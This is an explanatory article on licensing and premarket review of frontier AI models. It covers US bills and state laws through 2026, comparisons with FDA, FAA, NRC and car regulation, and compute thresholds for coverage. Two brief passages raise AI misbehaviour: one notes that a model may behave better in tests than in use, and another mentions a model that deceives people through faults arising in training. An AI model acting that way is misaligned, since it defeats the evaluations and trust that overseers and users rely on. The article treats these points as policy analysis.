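# Licensing and mandatory government review of AI systems

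## What mandatory review of AI systems means

Mandatory review of an AI system is a legal duty to submit the system to an outside examiner, usually a government agency or a government-approved body. Licensing goes further by requiring a company to have permission to do the work at all, and the company can lose that permission. Governments have long applied both kinds of rules to medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and banks. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed them for the most capable models, but American legislatures have mostly passed something weaker. People often use "licensing" loosely for all of these proposals, though they differ a good deal in what they would let a government refuse.

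### Frontier models, from training to update

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Such a model is first trained on a very large and varied body of text, usually to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can then translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code without separate training for each task. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, adds the condition that a frontier model *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper uses "could" because the rules would have to apply before anyone knew whether a model had such capabilities.

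The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Researchers asked a drug-discovery program for the most toxic molecules it could find and got over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should deal with cases like that. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a rough stand-in for capability. They proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than any model had used at the time.

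A frontier model is developed in stages, with no single point at which it is complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the stages for GPT-4 in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). Engineers first select the data and pre-train the model on it; for GPT-4 they reduced the amount of erotic text. People then give feedback on the model's answers, and further training on that feedback makes the answers safer and more useful. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. This work included red teaming, in which outside specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI releases new models gradually, to larger and larger groups.

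A model's capabilities keep changing after release. Customers fine-tune it (train it a little more on their own data) or connect it to search engines and other tools. Users also found that asking a language model to reason step by step improved its results. Models get a good deal of use before release, too. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that developers (the companies that train models) increasingly use highly capable models internally for AI research, with little outside oversight. Deployers, the companies that build a model into a product or service, get involved only later. A rule that applies only on the day of release therefore misses both the developer's earlier internal use and later changes in the model's capabilities.

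### The steps between no rule and a ban

Six steps lie between leaving developers alone and forbidding the work. Real laws combine them.

| Step | What the company must do | What the state can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Tell the government that it exists and which models it is building or selling | Nothing, though it can penalise a company that stays off the register |
| Disclosure | Publish or file set information, such as a safety plan, test results or incidents | Nothing, though it can penalise missing or false statements |
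| Outside audit | Let an independent examiner check its conduct or its models against a standard | Usually nothing in advance; it can penalise a missing audit or the failings that an audit turns up |
| Testing without a veto | Give government testers access to the model, normally before release | Nothing; the company hears the findings and decides for itself |
| Premarket approval | Submit evidence about a particular model and wait for an answer | The release of that model |
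| Licence for the company | Show that it is fit to do the work, keep to conditions and accept inspection | Permission to do the work, at the start or later by withdrawal |

Registration matters because a regulator cannot inspect a training run it does not know about. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025) proposes extending registration beyond companies and products to individual practitioners, including researchers, testers and key managers. The United States already registers most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and registration brings them under handling rules, security checks and inspections.

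Disclosure has become the usual American choice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that nearly every state bill and international scheme it examined has the same core, in which the developer writes a safety framework, assesses and reduces the risks, and publishes the framework, often with redactions. The weakness is that the company writes its own account, and readers have little to check it against.

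*Auditing of AI* (2024) compares outside audits of AI systems to financial audits. Auditors check financial transactions for correctness and legality, and can check an AI system for technical robustness and legal compliance in the same way. In 2021, New York City enacted a rule requiring outside audits of AI that employers use in hiring and similar decisions. The quality of an audit depends on the standard it applies, however, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues could find no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

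The United States has a voluntary form of government testing without the power to block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. A statute could require companies to submit their models for testing and still let them decide whether to release them. That would count as mandatory review, and it would probably have some force, since a developer that released a model despite a bad finding would have to explain its decision later.

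Premarket approval requires a company to wait for the regulator's decision, so a slow regulator holds the company back. Under all the lighter steps, the company may go ahead in the meantime. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but lists groundwork they should pursue before applying it to any model.

A government can license a company or an activity, and Anderljung and colleagues distinguish between licences to deploy a model and licences to develop one. A deployment licence resembles drug regulation, in that the developer shows that a new model meets safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would come earlier, and might require the developer to protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess risks before each new training run. Their closest comparison is the experimental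 aircraft, which needs a special certificate before anyone may test it. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they said that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

### Why act before harm

Companies can ordinarily sell a product first and be held responsible afterwards if it causes harm. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham told Sam Altman that if a ladder fails, "you can sue the people that made the ladder" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). The case for acting before AI systems are sold rests on doubts about whether holding companies responsible afterwards works for AI.

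One doubt about mandatory review is whether a regulator would know enough to judge a model. The developer runs the tests, sees the failures and watches its own staff use the model, while outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. A court can force the facts out after an accident, but a regulator trying to prevent one needs them sooner. Even the developer does not know everything about its model. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that some abilities show up only after a million people have used a model. Altman concluded that gradual release is itself a safety measure, which is a serious argument against relying too heavily on any single check before release. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that some abilities appear only after release, and argued that regulation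 should cover development, release and the period afterwards.

The second difficulty is that the threat of damages deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. American state bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and a small developer could not pay for harm on that scale. A company the size of Google or Microsoft could easily pay $1 billion, so for the largest developers the argument depends on much greater harms, or on the fact that compensation cannot undo deaths.

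Another argument for reviewing AI models before release is that some cannot be recalled afterward. A trained model consists of its weights, the numerical parameters that training has set, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable computers. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, cannot be recalled once it is released. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, so the argument is weaker for such models, unless somebody steals the weights. Theft can happen before release, which is one reason some people want rules for development too. Not every released model does harm, and open release lowers costs and lets academics study large models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026)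 makes the broader point that older systems of oversight dealt with risks that people could describe in advance and, mostly, undo.

Acting early also has drawbacks, and Anderljung and colleagues listed several for their own proposal. Rules written too soon may lock in a poor understanding of the technology and burden safety research. Regulators who know less than the companies may end up serving the companies' interests, and compliance costs may protect firms that are already large.

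### From licensing to disclosure and partly back

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also asked for independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. He told senators that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models available then did not need it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, which existing agencies could enforce.

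That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative framework. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from Blumenthal's office, described an independent oversight body and listed licence requirements among the framework's principles. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the licence would cover models like GPT-4 and "high risk" applications such as face recognition. Applicants would have to test for harm before deployment and disclose failures after launch. The oversight body could also audit companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Congress never enacted the framework.

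California came closer to binding rules with SB 1047, though the bill did not require developers to get a licence or official approval before releasing a model. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and file a statement of compliance. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

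In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that size and cost were the wrong test because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's author, however, that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

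Political support for mandatory review weakened. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a European-style system of prior approval, and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). Brad Smith of Microsoft also opposed preapproval, and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz said he thought nobody on his side was proposing it. Altman still held that self-regulation was insufficient, but said he had grown more afraid of rules going too far. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, are disclosure laws. Drafts of both required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement.

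Calls for binding review returned in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model amid reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered requiring government review before release, but settled in June on a voluntary order. Illinois approved a frontier AI bill, SB 315, requiring an outside audit. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. The Associated Press described the accord as relying on internal and external auditors in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *Who Can Say No?*, published the following month, proposes starting with supervision by contract but concedes that a contract will not bind a company unwilling to sign, and that lasting oversight will need laws that establish licensing,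 compulsory reporting and sanctions.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to obtain approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several bills awaiting the Congress that sits from January. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require developers to get approval first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in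 the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto from Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. The Associated Press found no consensus on what a final law should contain, and its list of the leading proposals (safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules) includes neither a licence nor premarket approval.

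## How drugs, aircraft, reactors and cars are cleared for use

Congress has never required AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, though it has required this kind of approval in other industries for most of a century. A company needs a federal agency's agreement before it may sell a new drug, put an airliner into service or run a nuclear reactor. A carmaker instead declares that its car meets the safety standards and starts selling it, and the regulator checks afterwards. People who want AI models reviewed usually have the FDA, which regulates drugs, in mind. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complained in *An FDA for AI?* that the comparison had rested mostly on vague metaphors, which they thought understandable early in a debate but a poor basis for policy. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.

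### Drugs

Under a 1906 law, the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale only after companies had started selling them. In 1937, as Cole Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe*, the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a strep throat drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale and giving the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended that period to 180 days and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

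A company today first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA an investigational new drug application containing the animal results, toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency's reviewers have 30 days to respond, according to *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research. They can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, and more often the reviewers send comments. The company can ignore their suggestions as long as the trial meets federal standards.

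Trials then run in three phases, and the company applies for approval if the results are good enough. The sizes and lengths below come from the FDA's guide and the review time from *Certified Safe*. The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Participants | Length | Purpose | Share that succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
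| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and more side effects | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit in a specific population and catch rarer or slower side effects | 55% |
| Application | None | 6 to 10 months | FDA decision | 92% |

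These rates multiply to 6.7%. Of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 470 get through it, 132 get through Phase 2, 72 get through Phase 3 and 67 reach the market. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* uses a sample of 10,954 programmes, each testing one drug for one disease, and puts the overall rate three years earlier at 7.9%.

Only five or six of the 1,000 fail after the company has applied, but the FDA's veto matters more than that number suggests, because companies drop drugs they expect the agency to refuse and its demands shape the trials. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, because the FDA sets a higher bar for release than they would set for themselves. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of approval to this testing and very little to the decision. The 6.7% doesn't measure how many dangerous drugs the system catches, because companies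 also abandon drugs that do not work well enough or because a competitor has a better one.

In its 2018 guide, the FDA asks companies for adequate data from two large controlled trials before they apply. A team including a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist reviews the application, and inspectors can check what the company has reported. The agency approves the drug for particular conditions and decides what the label may claim. It approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*.

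Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024 on the same measure. IQVIA attributes the length to slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials. An FDA review of six to ten months would take up less than a tenth of that time.

After approving a drug, the FDA can still order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market, and it collects reports of harm from companies and others. Nearly all recalls are voluntary, because a company that keeps selling a dangerous drug risks its reputation and a great deal of money. But companies generally cooperate less after approval, and they are less careful about finishing the studies they promised. For drugs approved in 2008, they had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments five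 years later, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. The agency has also fallen behind on inspecting factories. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 drug plants, or 42% of the registered total, were overdue for a safety check in 2024.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues separate approvals for the design, the factory, the individual aircraft and the airline. Mark and Scher (2025) describe the first two in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft and its component parts, and a production certificate lets the maker build copies of it.

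Most of the work goes into the type certificate. The manufacturer consults the FAA about a proposed design and then applies, and they agree on a certification basis, the list of requirements that the aircraft must meet. *Certified Safe* quotes two examples of how exact these requirements are. A two-engine aircraft that has reached 400 feet after take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and emergency lighting must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and it set 32 for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft.

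The manufacturer then plans how it will prove each item, builds prototypes and tests them on the ground and in the air. FAA staff read the reports, repeat a sample of the tests and send up their own pilots to check the flight data. For common requirements, the agency publishes circulars that explain an acceptable way to show compliance, so applicants do not have to invent one.

Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. A new aircraft built under a production certificate gets its airworthiness certificate without further proof, though the FAA may inspect the aircraft. An airline needs its own operating certificate, for which the FAA examines its maintenance, crew training, manuals and managers. The FAA can therefore stop a badly run airline from flying even if its aircraft are airworthy.

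The FAA has estimated that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an existing type takes three to five. It can also ground aircraft after certifying them, as it did in early 2024, when it kept Boeing's 737-9 MAX on the ground until airlines had inspected the aircraft. Salvador cites the safety record as evidence that the system works, counting two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, though the accident had more to do with air traffic than with aircraft design.

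### Reactors

A company building a nuclear reactor has traditionally needed two permissions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It first applies for a construction permit, with an analysis of the site and a preliminary design. Once the design is final, it applies for an operating licence, without which it cannot load fuel. The company may therefore spend billions of dollars on a plant before knowing whether it will be allowed to run it.

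The NRC's combined licence, introduced in 1989, deals with that problem by authorising construction and operation together. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the NRC checks the results before the company loads fuel. A reactor designer can also have a standard design certified in advance, without naming a site. Southern Nuclear applied for combined licences for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in March 2008. It received them in February 2012, and the first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023.

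Reviews of newer reactor designs routinely take more than three years. From 1,236 documents in NRC files, Dave and colleagues, who work at two national laboratories, reconstructed a typical review that took 42 months and $89 million in labour by the company and the regulator. They have a reason to stress the delay, because they want AI agents to handle much of the exchange between the two. In the case they describe, NuScale Power spent over $500 million and two million hours of work to get one design certified, and the NRC made about 4,000 formal requests for more information. NuScale was still changing the design during the review, including valves in the emergency cooling system, and reviewers had to revisit work they had already done after each big change.

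In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the NRC to finish reviews of new reactors within 18 months, less than half of that 42-month estimate. The NRC has also completed Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. Applicants may choose it over the older rules, which remain in force and which the agency wrote with large conventional plants in mind. Dave and colleagues point out that Part 53 changes what reviewers check but not how they check it. The deadline doesn't shorten the years a company spends preparing its application, and if a serious question is still open after 18 months, the agency must either refuse the design or approve it with doubts.

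### Cars

No federal agency approves the safety of a new car before it goes on sale. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for features such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection. The manufacturer itself determines that a car meets the standards, attaches a label certifying that it does, and starts selling it.

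NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale. It buys them from dealers, has laboratories test them against the standards, and collects complaints from drivers and reports of deaths and injuries from makers. A maker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars for free. If the maker disputes the defect, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing its side, but the maker can challenge the order in court, where the government has to prove its case.

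This lets makers sell cars quickly, but defects can take a long time to be fully recalled. Honda's first recall over exploding Takata airbags, in 2008, covered about 4,000 cars, and recalls eventually reached about 67 million airbags. Under the Clean Air Act, however, a maker must send emissions data to the Environmental Protection Agency and obtain a certificate before it may sell a new model. American law requires prior approval for a car's exhaust but not its brakes, so danger alone does not determine which system applies.

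### The four compared

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the regulator approves | A drug for stated conditions | A design, a factory, each aircraft and each airline | A plant on a site, and sometimes a standard design | Nothing for safety |
| When | Before human trials, then before sale | Before production, before each aircraft flies, and before an airline operates | Before construction and before operation | After sale, by testing samples and investigating defects |
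| Evidence | Animal studies and three phases of human trials | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests against a written list | Safety analysis of design and site, then inspections of the finished plant | The maker's own tests, later the regulator's tests and accident reports |
| Who decides | FDA | FAA | NRC | The maker, with NHTSA able to order a recall |
| Who must prove the case | The company | The company | The company | The government, if it wants a recall that the maker resists |
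| Time | About 10 years of clinical development, including 6 to 10 months of review | 5 to 9 years for a new type | Often over 3 years of review, now with an 18-month limit | No wait before sale |

The most important practical difference between these systems is who bears the burden of proof. A drug company cannot sell a drug if its results are inconclusive, while a car maker can keep selling a car if the evidence of a defect is inconclusive. Evidence about AI models is often inconclusive, so a law that did not clearly assign the burden of proof would leave the outcome of many reviews undecided. Current American law treats AI more like cars, except that car makers have detailed federal standards to certify against and AI developers do not.

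### Salvador's case for approving AI models

Salvador argues that approval could work for frontier models, with the aircraft type certificate as the template. In both industries, a company designs a product, spends heavily to build a version it can test, tests it, releases it and monitors it. Only very large training runs would need review, so the regulator would probably see fewer products than the FDA, which handles 46 drugs a year. Companies also know far more about their models than the government does, and the need for approval would give them a reason to share that knowledge. A licence to train would let the regulator insist on good security before there was a model to steal.

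The scheme has five stages, and a company needs the regulator's agreement to move from one to the next:

1. A company that plans to use more than 10^26 operations in training reports the plan.
2. Before training, it submits the model's design, its data, a timetable and its safety and security measures. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points along the way.
3. During training, the regulator compares the predictions with test results and can pause a run that gets too far ahead of them. Meanwhile the two sides write the certification basis and plan the tests.
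4. After training, the company carries out the tests. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests and may keep some private tests of its own.
5. After release, the company reports incidents, accepts inspections and tests the model again from time to time.

If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, alter the model or ask to release it for a narrower use. Much of this is sensible, particularly the overlap in the third stage, where the regulator would prepare the review during the months of training. Drug companies, by contrast, plan each trial from the results of the last one, which takes years.

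The difficulty for AI is the certification basis. A 1.2% climb gradient is a usable requirement because engineers know what a climbing aircraft needs and pilots can measure it. Salvador does not propose a list of requirements for AI, and suggests that early versions rely more on general principles while regulators learn. The scheme's list of major challenges includes writing a complete set of requirements and finding experiments that reliably test them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has already objected to the White House's 2026 evaluations of new models on the ground that no one knows what would make a model safe enough to release.

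### Where the comparison breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a product based on the results. For this to work, they argue, regulators must be able to identify the product and its maker, measure its risks, and see both the tests and any attempt to avoid them. These conditions hold fairly well for drugs, partly because of law, insurance and the medical professions, but they find many of them missing for frontier AI.

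A drug has a stated use, which a company can test directly in a trial, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Salvador proposes that the regulator approve a model for a particular setting, with different requirements for models used by trusted employees and models offered to the public. This helps control who may use a model but does little about what members of the public will ask it to do. A drug's use is not completely fixed either, because doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions the FDA has not approved them to treat. But doctors are trained professionals whom patients can sue, and a model has no equivalent of the doctor between it and the user.

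Risk is harder to measure for AI systems than for drugs. Regulators have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know what to look for and roughly how it develops. If a company gives a drug to 3,000 people and none suffers liver failure, the regulator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because at any higher rate *p* the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − *p*)^3000, would be under 5%. This reasoning requires that the 3,000 people resemble future patients and that everyone agrees on what counts as a case. Someone who wants an AI system's help with a weapon is nothing like a random user and will keep rewording the request until something works, so 3,000 harmless answers to test questions are weak evidence of how the system would respond to that person.

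Carpenter and Ezell add that AI may cause harms nobody has thought of. Testers tend to look for what they can already imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests on the American mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices. A model, unlike a drug, may also behave better in tests than in use. Reactors are easier to assess because engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate how a plant will respond to many kinds of failure before anyone builds it. Developers cannot yet do the same for a model, though research on models' internal workings may eventually help.

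An aircraft has a fixed design, and the FAA reviews changes to it. A model keeps changing after release, and Carpenter and Ezell see no obvious point at which a changed model becomes a new product. Salvador proposes that the company notify the regulator of further training and, for significant changes, rerun a sample of the tests while the model stays in use. NuScale's experience is an example of review without such a shortcut. The timescales also differ, since training typically takes several months and even a six-month review could last as long. Mark and Scher consider approval sound policy but worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

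The FAA certifies factories and individual aircraft because one aircraft may come out worse than the next. This is unnecessary for AI models because copies of a model are identical, so a regulator that has examined one has examined them all. But an unreleased model is still worth stealing, whereas a drug that fails its trials is of little use to a thief. The nearest equivalent of a factory certificate would therefore be approval of the security of the data centre that holds the model. Copying also makes it much harder to withdraw a model than to ground aircraft, as the FAA can do, because nobody can recall the copies that strangers have downloaded.

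A regulator also has to know what companies are doing. People cannot easily sell a new medicine in secret, since insurers pay only for recognised treatments, and trials involve hospitals and funding agencies. Government examiners watch banks even more closely, and the United States had over 60,000 of them as of 2022. Frontier AI has nothing comparable. Carpenter and Ezell do see one advantage for regulators, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice it. The advantage would shrink if cheaper training let many small developers build dangerous models, or if developers moved to countries with weaker rules.

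Some of the drug system's force should still carry over to AI. Drug companies want the FDA's good opinion because their future profits depend on further approvals. Frontier AI developers also depend on releasing new models, so a regulator that could delay a release would have leverage over them that fines do not provide. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar point, observing that rich technology companies often treat fines as a budgeted expense.

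Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to requiring approval for AI are enforcing the rules and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took the better part of a century to develop, alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could teach regulators how to test models before they get the power to block them. Carpenter and Ezell also raise an objection to waiting, which is that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. By contrast, after the sulfanilamide disaster killed more than 100 people, Congress was able to fix the law the following year.

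## Which companies would be covered

Unlike drug law, which requires approval for every new drug, a law on frontier models needs a test for which companies it covers, because many companies build or adapt AI systems but only a few make the kind that people want reviewed. This test, or trigger, is a fact about a model or a company that makes the legal duties apply. Most legislators have chosen the amount of computing used in training, usually with a financial test added so that the heaviest duties fall on rich companies.

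### The possible triggers

Since 2023, training compute has been the most popular criterion for deciding which companies to cover. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that among models of the same type, training compute is closely correlated with capability, and that companies can measure it fairly easily. The largest models also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Compute can give regulators some warning of a new model, too. "Scaling laws" roughly predict a model's performance from its training inputs, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could use them to prepare while a company was still assembling the chips.

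Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a laboratory can spend billions on development before it has many customers. A threshold based on development spending would cover such a laboratory. A threshold based on market value would too, but a private company's value is based on the price investors last paid for its shares and can change suddenly.

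Tested capability is the most direct trigger for coverage, because the law is meant to address dangerous abilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues against relying on this trigger for now. Researchers still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, and the abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. If a developer's legal duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. Someone would also have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law required testing it.

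The last option is to decide coverage by field of use. Texas legislators considered a bill of this kind, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that make, distribute or use AI for decisions that materially affect people's access to things like banking, insurance and jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the wording was broad enough that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They also doubt that rules on use can deal with a model that deceives people, since the bank or employer using it is unlikely to notice a fault that arose in training.

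### Counting training compute

A company can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed it actually achieves, and the length of the run in seconds. Take 20,000 chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second. They spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume 35% utilisation, and run them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

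20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 operations

The model crosses a threshold of 10^25 operations on the 17th day of training and finishes at about half of 10^26. The same chips would need 165 days to reach 10^26, and about 37,000 of them would need 90 days. The company can calculate all this before training starts, which no capability test allows. The run takes 43 million chip-hours and costs about $86 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company would need nearly a dozen such runs, or a lot of other research, to spend $1 billion.

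Deciding which computing to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. Most of the computing used to go into pretraining, but developers now also use a good deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates from 2025 that the work after pretraining took 10 to 20% of the total, and many observers expected that share to grow. At 20%, adding this work to the pretraining run above would bring the total to 6.8 × 10^25. The same company would cross 10^26 if the work after pretraining took a little under half of the total.

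Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and legislators would have to decide whether the computing used to generate that data counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so legislators would also have to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. If models come to learn continuously while people use them, it may become impossible to say when training ended. Legislators could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently, and the same model could then be covered in one state and exempt in another.

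The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Its definition has no rule for generated data or failed runs. It also counts all "integer or floating-point operations" equally, although chips typically do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A company could therefore double its official count without doing twice as much useful training.

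### Thresholds in laws and proposals

The table lists the coverage tests as of early December 2026. "Revenue" in the American laws and the FRONTIER Act means gross revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

| Rule | Status | Training compute | Money test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 | None for basic duties; over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year for the strictest |
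| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | Over 10^26 | Same as California |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Introduced in September 2025 | Over 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Introduced in July 2026 | Over 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | As above | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
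| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | As above | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Anthropic's proposal | Published in June 2026 | Over 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | In force | Over 10^25, which a developer can contest | None |
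| Jayapal's charter framework | Outline published in October 2026 | None | None for coverage; a value of $1 billion decides who grants the charter |

The California figures come from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Unlike California's law, New York's original law also had a $100 million minimum for computing costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*).

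The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 can avoid the stricter rules by trying to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. This is the only law in the table that takes account of actual capability. President Trump's voluntary order of June 2026 has no figure. It leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

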